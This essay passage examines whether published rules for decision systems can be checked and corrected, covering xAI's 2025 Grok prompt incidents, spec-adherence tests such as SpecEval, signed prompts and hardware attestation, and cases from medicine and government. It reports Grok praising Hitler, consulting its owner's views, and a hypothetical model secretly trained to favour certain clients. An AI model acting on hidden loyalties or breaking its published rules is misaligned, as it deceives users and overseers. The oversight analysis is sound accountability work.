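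A few hours after Cereblab published the findings, xAI's servers began sending the program a new setting that turned the uploads off, though users still had the same version. Someone who had read all of that version's code could have found the upload feature but could not have known whether xAI had switched it on.

Different users may also get different versions. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier audits which found that companies may serve compressed variants of their models without disclosing it. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X, its sister social network, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that people could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app and post them on X. The announcement mentioned only the account on X, so it may have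 been true, but many readers probably thought it covered Grok everywhere. A company's staff may also use an internal model with instructions that no customer sees.

Finally, a language model may not follow the text. An ordinary program that contains the line "refuse if savings exceed £10,000" refuses every claim from someone with savings above that limit, but in a language model the same sentence is one of many influences on the words it produces. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that these models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

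### Grok's instructions in 2025

Hall was talking about Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers questions on X. Its prompts caused three scandals in 2025, and xAI began publishing the prompts after the second.

In February, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said Musk wasn't involved and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the employee thought the change would help, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. xAI didn't yet publish its prompts, but it deliberately let Grok reveal them to anyone who asked.

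On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. According to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, the company didn't say who had made the change. That person had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

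xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the promise.

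Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added public instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the new text on 7 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, covered it the next morning, about seven hours before xAI had to turn the bot off. Outsiders saw the change within days and could criticise it. But the prospect of criticism didn't deter xAI from making the change, perhaps because Musk had been promising for weeks to overhaul the chatbot's politics.

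On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and gave an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that supplies the bot's instructions had added a set of retired ones, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to join in when a thread was full of hatred.

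In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the line about offending people didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, a fact xAI hadn't mentioned. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so nothing forced it to match what the bot received. For those 16 hours, the bot ran on a longer set of instructions than the one the public could read.

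It isn't certain which text caused the problem. The timing supports xAI's account, since the problem peaked within hours of the code update, whereas the public instructions had changed a few days earlier. But Michigan Public reports that xAI also removed the public line about political incorrectness on 8 July, which suggests that the company had doubts about it too. Outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's experiments at the time because they didn't have the hidden lines.

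Chan's GovAI essay on adherence describes the July incident as an unauthorised change to the system prompt. xAI gave that explanation for the May incident, but attributed the July one to a mistake in a code update. The two faults need different safeguards. Requiring a colleague to approve every edit to the prompt could stop a rogue employee, but would not necessarily stop an update elsewhere in the code from bringing back instructions that someone approved long ago. xAI also had a procedure for testing changes to the bot, according to a repost of its full statement in *Groks instructies*, but the update still reached the public.

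The next model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, though its published prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports Willison's explanation that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI responded by adding instructions for Grok to give its own reasoned view and ignore what third parties wrote about it. Willison (2025) could follow these edits in the public history, including a later one that added only the words "even when asked".

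Public versions of a prompt also let people link particular instructions to particular answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper put political questions to Grok as its prompt changed. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A system prompt evidently influences a model strongly but doesn't fully control it.

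### Whether models follow their developers' specifications

If the right text is in place, the remaining question is how often the model follows it. Ahmed and colleagues measured this for behaviour specifications. They started from a modest standard, that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own document in the opinion of the developer's own model. Their method, SpecEval, works like this:

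1. Split the document into separate statements, such as an instruction to be "rationally optimistic".
2. Have a language model (GPT-4.1) invent situations that test each statement, for example a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. It writes prompts for each situation and uses scores from earlier rounds to improve them.
3. Keep 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers.
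4. Give the prompts to the model under test.
5. Show each answer to a judge, also a language model, with the statement and some examples. The judge decides whether the answer complies.

The team tested 16 models from six companies on 2,360 prompts. Only three of the companies had published something that the researchers counted as a behaviour specification:

| Developer | Statements | Prompts | Share of answers that complied, by the developer's own judge |
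|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The researchers chose prompts that would produce some failures, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's ordinary answers broke OpenAI's rules. They also tested each company against a different document, which makes the figures a poor way to rank the companies. Google's document was a 2022 list of rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, and Chan notes that it's unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. A developer's model might also judge its own answers leniently, but the results were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of all three companies' models.

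Some of the low scores reflect a fault in the document rather than the model. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When a test described an emergency, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models were right and fault the specification's wording. Training a model to raise this score could make it less likely to help save a life. Adherence tests can therefore expose a mis-specified rule, but only if someone reads the individual failures as well as the total score.

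*BMMS* (2026) tested an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 against the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec that allow no exceptions, using prompts that put pressure on the model to break them. GPT-5.5 broke them 31.7% of the time. GPT-4o did so 41.5% of the time, but it was 16 months older than the edition of the Model Spec used in the test, so OpenAI couldn't have trained it on that text. Surprisingly, two models whose makers had no part in writing the Model Spec broke the same rules less often than OpenAI's models, at rates of 22.0% and 23.2%.

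The paper also found that every model, including those with no connection to either document, did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec. The constitution seems easier to satisfy, so a high score on it may partly reflect what Anthropic chose to require.

How violations are counted also affects how well a model appears to follow its rules. A model that breaks a rule in 30% of tests has a 66% chance of breaking it at least once in three independent tests. If a single violation counts as breaking a rule, GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the firm rules in the Model Spec. On the constitution, by the same measure, Claude Sonnet broke 9.1% and Claude Haiku broke none.

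OpenAI has also begun to test its models against the Model Spec and has released a set of test cases. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) cites both. Outsiders can use the public cases to repeat the tests, though a developer could also train a model to pass them.

### What developers could report

Chan wants developers to publish this kind of evidence regularly. For each behaviour in a specification, the report that accompanies a new model would give a test result or explain why there isn't one. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows why this is needed. The report covers whether the model avoids destroying data, but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when the Model Spec requires it.

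Developers would also publish results from real use and keep a list of serious violations. For each one, they would describe how bad it was, how they investigated and fixed it, and what they changed afterwards. xAI's statement about July 2025 contains much of this, so developers could plausibly do what the proposal asks.

The other half of Chan's proposal concerns the processes behind these results. A developer might name an employee responsible for adherence, say how often the company tests for it, and explain whether staff may report serious violations to outsiders. It could also describe how it prevents unauthorised changes to the prompt. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no such measures, though it came after all three Grok scandals.

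Chan concedes that outsiders may not be able to check these reports, and that developers could make honest mistakes or misrepresent the results. The numbers may also be hard to interpret. Over a million conversations, 95% adherence means 50,000 violations and 98% means 20,000, but the apparent improvement may come from easier tests, and a low score may reflect a difficult rule rather than a careless developer. Two companies' tests of nominally the same behaviour may not be comparable. The most useful details, such as how a company generates its training data, are often the ones it most wants to keep from competitors.

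Reporting could also lead developers to write the vaguer specifications that Chan warns about, or to leave out difficult behaviours. Chan hopes they would still work on those behaviours privately and publish them once they succeeded. Even if they did, users would have no promise to hold the company to until then. A public record of changes would at least show when a company deleted or softened a rule, though not when it decided against writing one.

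Chan also raises the possibility that companies that build on someone else's model should publish their own specifications. This is probably the more useful idea for decision models, because the benefits office has to specify how to count a claimant's joint account, and OpenAI won't do that for it.

### Proving which text is running

Adherence tests measure a model's behaviour, but they don't show whether the published prompt is the one in use. Engineers have three main ways to connect the two:

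| Remedy | What an outsider can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | What the developer published and when it changed | In use at xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Signed release | Who approved a file, and that nobody has altered it since | Routine for ordinary software, but apparently not for chatbots' prompts |
| Hardware attestation | Which program and prompt a server has loaded | The hardware exists; Chan suggests its use for prompts |

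A version history stores every edit with its date and usually its author. Git, the system behind GitHub, also makes it hard to rewrite the past. It gives each version *v*ₙ a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*v*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a hash function, which cryptographic commitments also use. If a developer quietly alters an old version, every later fingerprint changes, and anyone who saved a copy can notice. But the history contains only what the developer puts into it. The French site Developpez reports in *xAI a publié le code source de l'agent de codage IA* (2026) that, after the uploads scandal, xAI published the source code of Grok Build, about 844,530 lines, as a single version with no earlier history. Readers could study the current program but not how the upload feature had developed.

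Willison proposes that xAI's public copy of its prompts update automatically whenever the company deploys a new version. This would prevent accidental failures to update it. But a copy of the prompt file would still have lacked the July instructions if, as xAI's account suggests, other code added them afterwards.

Signed releases let a server reject prompts that were never approved. The developer calculates a fingerprint of the approved prompt and signs it with a secret key. The server checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses to load the prompt if the check fails. If the server requires signatures from two people with separate keys, an employee acting alone can't change the prompt unless she can also change the server's checking program. Signatures alone wouldn't have stopped the retired instructions from coming back in July, because old files keep their valid signatures.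 The server would also have to check that a file is the current version.

Users can't see whether the server really makes these checks. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem by having a processor vouch for what it is running:

1. The developer publishes the prompt and the program that passes it to the model, so anyone can calculate their fingerprints.
2. The processor's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip, where the developer can't read it.
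3. When the server starts, the chip loads the program and prompt into protected memory and calculates their fingerprints itself.
4. A user's software sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
5. The user's software checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with the published ones.
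6. The user then sends her question through an encrypted connection that only the program in protected memory can read. Otherwise, the developer could show her the certificate of an honest server and answer from a different one.

In the July incident, the result of step 3 would have depended on what the chip measured. If it measured only the prompt file, it would have confirmed that the file was correct while other code added the retired lines. The chip has to measure the program that assembles the complete text for the model, and that program must not accept instructions from anywhere else. The same goes for settings that arrive from a remote server, like the one that switched off Grok Build's uploads.

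Chan says a developer could commit to this remedy in future, but warns that it may make the system slower. A developer might accept the slowdown only if its competitors did too. Users would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and most would rely on a journalist or researcher to run the check. Relying on them may be enough, provided the developer can't tell who is checking and send everyone else to a different server.

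### An aim that no document mentions

Even an exact match between the published prompt and the running one doesn't show what the model learned in training. Suppose a vendor secretly trains a model to favour claims prepared by a certain advice company, and a benefits office uses that model. The office's prompt gives the correct savings limit, and the chip confirms that the server has loaded the prompt. The model applies the limit correctly in clear cases, but when it isn't obvious whether money in a joint account belongs to the claimant, it decides in favour of the advice company's clients.

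The chip could also confirm the fingerprint of the model's weights, which would prove that the office is using the same model that reviewers tested. But nobody can reliably tell from billions of weights whether the model treats claims differently depending on the adviser. A tester could expose this by submitting the same ambiguous claim twice and changing only the adviser's name, if she thought to try it.

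Chan accepts that even perfect adherence to a published specification wouldn't rule out a secret loyalty. Chan would like developers to describe, among other processes, how they audit training data for such loyalties. An audit would at least examine the data through which a loyalty would be introduced, but outsiders would need access to that data, or trust in whoever had it, to know that the audit was honest.

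A model can also pick up an aim that nobody intended, as Grok 4 may have done when it looked up Musk's opinions. People noticed the lookups because they could see its searches. If Grok had shown only its final answers, they would have had to infer the aim from the opinions it gave.

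## Whether a discovered fault gets corrected

Someone who finds a bad rule usually can't change it, so whoever controls the rule has to accept the criticism and act on it. The Dual_EC_DRBG random-number method stayed in the American standard for almost seven years after two Microsoft researchers showed how it could hide a secret key. A multiplier for Black patients in the standard estimate of kidney function lasted even longer, although every kidney specialist could read it.

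### The race coefficient

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Measuring this filtration directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood creatinine. The estimate is usually above 90 for a healthy young adult, and one below 15 usually means kidney failure.

In 1999 an American research team published a formula that multiplied the estimate by 1.18 if the patient was Black. A simplified version raised the multiplier to 1.21. An improved formula followed in 2009 and became the usual one in the United States:

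estimate for a Black patient = 1.159 × estimate for anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex

The developers included the multiplier because Black participants in their studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine. They thought greater muscle mass might explain the difference.

The multiplier did the most harm near thresholds. In the United States, an adult begins to build up waiting time for a donated kidney when her estimate falls to 20 or she starts dialysis. If the 2009 formula gave a white woman an estimate of 18, it gave a Black woman with the same test results 20.9, so only the white woman's waiting time could begin. Unless she needed dialysis first, the Black woman did not qualify until her estimate without the multiplier fell to 17.3. If that estimate fell by two points a year, she qualified about 16 months later than a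 white woman with the same test results.

All of this was public. The formula was in medical journals, and many laboratory reports printed two results side by side, one of them for African Americans. In 2008 a South African team reported that the older formula worked better for Black South Africans without the multiplier. Dorothy Roberts, an American law professor, criticised the multiplier in a widely watched talk in 2015. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped it in 2017, and Eneanya, Yang and Reese took up the argument in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2019. In September 2021, 22 years after the multiplier was introduced, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that ignores race.

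### Why an open formula lasted so long

One reason is that the multiplier improved accuracy by the usual measure. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, compared three versions with directly measured kidney function in 2021. The typical errors, in the same units as the estimate, were:

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
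| 2009 formula without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier and changing nothing else would have roughly doubled the typical error for Black patients, so specialists who judged the formula by its average accuracy had a respectable reason to keep it. Those who worried about underestimates did too, because an underestimate can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug or turn away a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney.

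The critics' main objection was that race is a poor stand-in for biology. Muscle mass varies widely among Black people, and the formula didn't specify how to treat someone with one Black parent. The critics also thought that delaying care for a group that already had more kidney failure was the worse error. Average accuracy can't settle that argument, so the multiplier was a less obvious mistake than the outdated drug code that broke Boston's thyroid alert.

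The formula also had no single owner. Researchers published it, professional bodies recommended it, and thousands of laboratories ran it. A hospital could drop the multiplier on its own, as Beth Israel did, but its results would then differ from those of nearby laboratories that kept it. Most hospitals seem to have waited for national guidance.

Finally, the patients harmed by the multiplier had little chance of noticing. A Black patient with an estimate of 20.9 had not received a refusal they could appeal, and probably took the higher number as good news. The specialists who understood the formula were not harmed by leaving it in place.

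The evidence about the formula changed little between 2019 and 2020, but pressure to correct it grew. Medical students campaigned against the multiplier, the murder of George Floyd drew attention to racism in medicine, and the chairman of a powerful committee in Congress wrote to medical societies about their use of race. The kidney organisations formed their task force in the summer of 2020. Publicity helped to bring about the correction, which came long after the formula was published.

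The task force could only advise laboratories, but the national transplant network's rules bind every transplant hospital. In 2022 the network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates to decide when waiting time begins. It also gave them a year from January 2023 to find Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed and apply to restore their lost waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received an average of two years' credit, according to the organisation that ran the network.

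The credit could move a patient up the list, but it came too late for people who had died waiting. It also depended on old records, since a hospital had to show that a patient would have qualified earlier without the multiplier.

### A remedy from a court in Arkansas

Arkansas corrected a faulty rule much faster, because the people it harmed noticed immediately and could sue. The state pays for carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend how many hours of care they should get. Then the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by about 60 facts about their health and abilities, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

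*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and had been getting 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 a nurse reassessed her, entered the answers into a computer, and told her she would now get 32. The nurse couldn't explain the result.

Dobbs was one of many people who contacted Legal Aid of Arkansas, a group that provides free lawyers. Two errors came to light during its lawsuits. The company that wrote the software had used a version of the algorithm that didn't properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people, in most cases by reducing their hours.

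Researchers had already described a version of the algorithm in an academic journal, but the article would not have exposed either error, because both were in the state's software. The lawyers made progress because their clients' results looked wrong and a court could make officials and the algorithm's designer answer questions.

In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm. He ruled that the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments, as state law required. The ruling was not based on the coding errors. When officials tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, he blocked that too. The state switched to a different assessment the following year.

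A duty to publish therefore helped these people even though the state had broken it, because a court could cancel a rule that officials had adopted without the required notice. But the judge didn't decide how much care anyone needed, and after such a ruling a state can hold a proper consultation and adopt the same bad rule again.

The case still took more than two years and needed lawyers who would work without pay. A person whose hours fall from 56 to 32 has a stronger reason to look for a lawyer than a patient whose clinical alert never appears, so protection against a bad alert depends more on the hospital that uses it.

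### A label for clinical software

A federal rule called HTI-1 required sellers of certified patient-record software to provide a list of "source attributes" for the decision tools they supplied. From January 2025, American hospitals could therefore use the software itself to look up some of what they needed to know about an alert. The requirement reached most of American medicine, since 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

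For predictive tools, such as a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, there were 31 attributes. A doctor's blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarises them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- what it was for and which patients it suited;
- its known risks and limits;
- what data it had learned from;
- how the developer had tested it and how well it performed;
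- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

The list for alerts that follow fixed rules was shorter. It covered the research or guideline behind the alert, its developer, who had funded the technical work, the dates of any revisions, and whether the alert used certain personal facts, including race. If the kidney formula had been part of such an alert, a hospital could have learned from the label that the formula used race, which every kidney specialist already knew.

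The question about funding is central to the Practice Fusion case, but federal certification standards already covered the funding of rule-based alerts when the company launched its pain alert in 2016. The requirement didn't stop the alert. A label helps only if the seller fills it in truthfully and a customer reads it, and a drug company's marketers can edit an alert without appearing on the list.

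HTI-1 had an advantage over ordinary publication because a hospital could leave a tool switched off if it disliked what it read. Kidney specialists who disliked the race multiplier couldn't make other people's laboratories stop using it. HTI-1 also required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, so it didn't rely entirely on readers.

### Why the agency removed the label

On 29 December 2025 the agency responsible for the rule, now called the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), proposed to delete both the attributes and the duty to manage risks. The proposal, known as HTI-5, refers to the attributes as a "model card". ONC gave its reasons in the Federal Register (2025):

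1. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.
2. The agency had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at an attribute, or that the labels had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm.
3. It had expected large benefits, including savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models, and saw no sign of them.
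4. The duty applied to certified software but not to other companies that sold similar tools.
5. Developers found the duty expensive and said that it held back innovation.
6. President Trump had revoked an earlier order on AI safety, whose aims the label shared, and had told agencies to review rules that might obstruct American leadership in AI.

The claim that busy clinicians don't read labels is plausible. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's formula while doing another task became worse at spotting its mistakes. The complaint about uneven treatment is also fair, though it could equally justify extending the duty to the other companies.

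The evidence that the labels had failed was much weaker. Hospitals had had them for less than a year and had little reason to publish which attributes their staff had read. The agency's source for the claim about clinicians was a letter from the software sellers' trade association, dated April 2025, less than four months after the labels first appeared. We can infer very little about whether the labels could work from a lack of public evidence after so short a time.

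The agency also focused mostly on clinicians at work, who may not have been the label's most important readers. A hospital committee can study a label once, before buying a tool, and protect every patient the tool would have affected. According to Nonalgorithmic, some respondents to the proposal made this argument, naming hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams as the label's real readers.

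### What the public comments changed

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that HTI-5, which covered much more than AI, drew over 6,400 public comments. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the existing requirements for decision tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label. Other hospitals and clinicians complained that without standard disclosures they would have to investigate AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the comments on the model card opposed its removal.

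ONC removed it anyway, in a final rule published on 28 October 2026 and effective 28 December. The rule deletes the attributes for both predictive tools and rule-based alerts, as well as the duty to manage risks.

The comments did influence other parts of the rule. ONC proposed abolishing 34 of its 60 certification requirements but abolished only 14. It kept its privacy and security requirements, for example, and delayed changes that rural hospitals said they weren't ready for, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. But an American agency has to consider public comments without being bound by them, and the hospitals that wanted the label had no vote on it.

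Certified software must still support user feedback on rule-based alerts. Such feedback exposed the needless alert about cyclosporine eye drops, so this requirement may catch more faults of that kind than a label would. But the requirement doesn't make anyone act on the feedback.

Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again each time the seller updates the model. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not employ anyone who could judge the answers. Some tools also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and federal law against discrimination still applies. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

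### Medicare's checks on its own vendors

A government that pays for a decision model can check it without a public label. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. The companies that run the software earn part of their pay from the money refusals save, so they have a reason to refuse too often.

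Nonalgorithmic describes records from the first three months of the trial. The agency that runs Medicare sent formal demands to four of the six companies over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. It didn't announce the demands. The public found out about them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and released a set of them in October 2026.

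In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Of every 100 requests, the AI did not approve 38, and clinicians then approved 22 of those, or 58%. Some of the 22 may not have been errors, because a system designed to be cautious might pass every doubtful request to a person. But if the software had made the final decision, the patients in that group would have gone without treatment that a clinician thought Medicare should cover.

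Medicare oversaw the companies confidentially. It could see their results and, as their customer, had the authority to make demands. The clinicians' reviews corrected individual decisions, but the figures don't show whether any company then improved its software, a question outsiders couldn't have asked without the lawsuit.

### Peer review in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires outside review before a federal department starts to use a decision model. The department fills in a questionnaire, called an algorithmic impact assessment, that places the system at one of four levels according to how seriously and permanently it could affect people.

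| Level | Likely effect | Review before launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slight and brief | None |
| II | Moderate and short-term | At least one expert |
| III | High and hard to reverse | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts |

The experts can come from another part of government, a university, a charity or a specialist company that the department hires. Instead of consulting them, the department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Since 2023 it has also had to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before using the system.

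This is a sensible combination of confidential review and publication. An expert can examine details that the department keeps private, and everyone can read at least a summary of her opinion. If she warns that a savings limit is wrong and the department ignores her, a newspaper can later quote the warning.

But the directive only requires the department to consult the expert, and the department can reject her advice. The department also chooses her and fills in the questionnaire that determines whether it has to consult her. And a review before launch can't catch faults that appear later, like the one in Boston's thyroid alert. Departments have a separate duty to monitor results, which might catch those faults.

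Few peer reviews can have been published so far, because every system that needs one also needs an impact assessment, and departments had published only around twenty assessments by 2024. There should be even fewer reviews than assessments, since Level I systems need only the assessment. In the same year, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed 303 automated tools in use across the federal government. Many of these tools predate the directive or don't make decisions about people, so the small number of assessments doesn't prove that departments were breaking the rules.

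### Transparency records in Britain

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began in 2021, is a form on which government departments describe their algorithmic tools, with no outside review. It covers who owns and who supplied a tool, why the department uses it, what data it relies on, how staff are involved and what the risks are. In February 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments to complete the form for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

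Departments were slow to comply. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, counted only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after they became compulsory. The collection has grown since. In 2023, when the official collection held only a handful of records, a legal charity called the Public Law Project had already listed 41 government tools.

Even a complete record may not help a reader find a wrong rule. The form calls for a general account of how a tool works, which a department can give without publishing its thresholds or code. If a benefits office had typed £1,000 instead of £10,000 as a savings limit, its record could still truthfully say that the tool checks claimants' savings against a limit. The records are more useful for finding out that a tool exists, so that people know what to ask about.

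Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a learned model to flag claims for benefit advances that may be fraudulent. In February 2024 its staff tested whether the model treated groups differently, and found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and newspapers reported it that December. The department replied that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a member of staff always made the final decision.

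Even if staff correct the model's mistakes, as the department says, a person the model wrongly flags could still wait longer for her money. The department itself also decided whether the disparities called for a change. The British requirement is government policy rather than law, so a department faces no penalty for leaving a record out. The French duty to publish carries no penalty either.

### Less disclosure by AI developers

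Companies that make general-purpose models have mostly been free to decide what to disclose, and some evidence suggests they now disclose less. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere score each company out of 100 on how much it reveals about its main model, from the training data to the effects on users. In December 2025 Wan, Klyman and colleagues reported that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 in the previous year's index.

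IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they had used, and how people used their models after release.

Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The researchers added new questions and assessed several companies, including xAI, for the first time. A newcomer with a low score pulls down the average even if no company has become more secretive. However, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Newcomers can't explain those falls, though harder questions might explain some of them.

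The index mostly measures how much companies disclose about building and releasing their models, not whether they publish the rules their models should follow. It still matters to the benefits office that builds on someone else's model, because the office can write its own rules carefully and know almost nothing about the data that shaped the rest of the model's behaviour. The researchers can embarrass a company with a low score, but they can't force it to disclose more.

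### Who could read, who cared and who could act

These cases differ in who could see the rule, who had a reason to examine it, and who could force a change:

| Case | Who could read the rule | Who had a reason to | Who could compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney formula | Everyone | Black patients, who rarely knew about it; some doctors and students | Nobody for laboratories; the transplant network for waiting times |
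| Arkansas home care | The state and its supplier; lawyers, after they sued | People who lost hours of care | A court |
| US clinical software, 2025–2026 | Customers could read a description | Hospital safety and buying teams | Each hospital, for its own tools |
| Medicare's trial | The companies; Medicare saw their results | Medicare, patients and doctors | Medicare |
| Canadian federal systems | The department and its reviewers; others may see a summary | The reviewers | The department and its superiors |
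| British government tools | The department; others see a description | Claimants and campaigners | The department; a court, if the tool breaks the law |
| General-purpose AI models | The developer; others see what it discloses | Customers and researchers | Mostly the developer; regulators in some places |

The kidney formula, the most open rule in the table, lasted the longest. The least open rules drew a response within about two years in Arkansas and about three months in Medicare's trial, though not because they were secret. In both cases, someone who was losing out, or who was responsible for people who were, could order a change or ask a court to order one. The kidney formula had thousands of expert readers, but few of them stood to lose anything, and none could change it for the whole country.

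Seven cases can't establish a general rule, especially since most are well known because something went wrong. The faults also differed in kind. A court can recognise a coding error for cerebral palsy more easily than it can decide whether race belongs in a medical formula. Specialists might have argued about the multiplier for years even if one official had been in charge of it.

How much a correction can repair also depends on what the bad rule took away. The transplant network could give patients back their waiting time because it is a number in a database. Arkansas could restore Tammy Dobbs's hours of care from then on, but nobody could retroactively give her the help she had missed.
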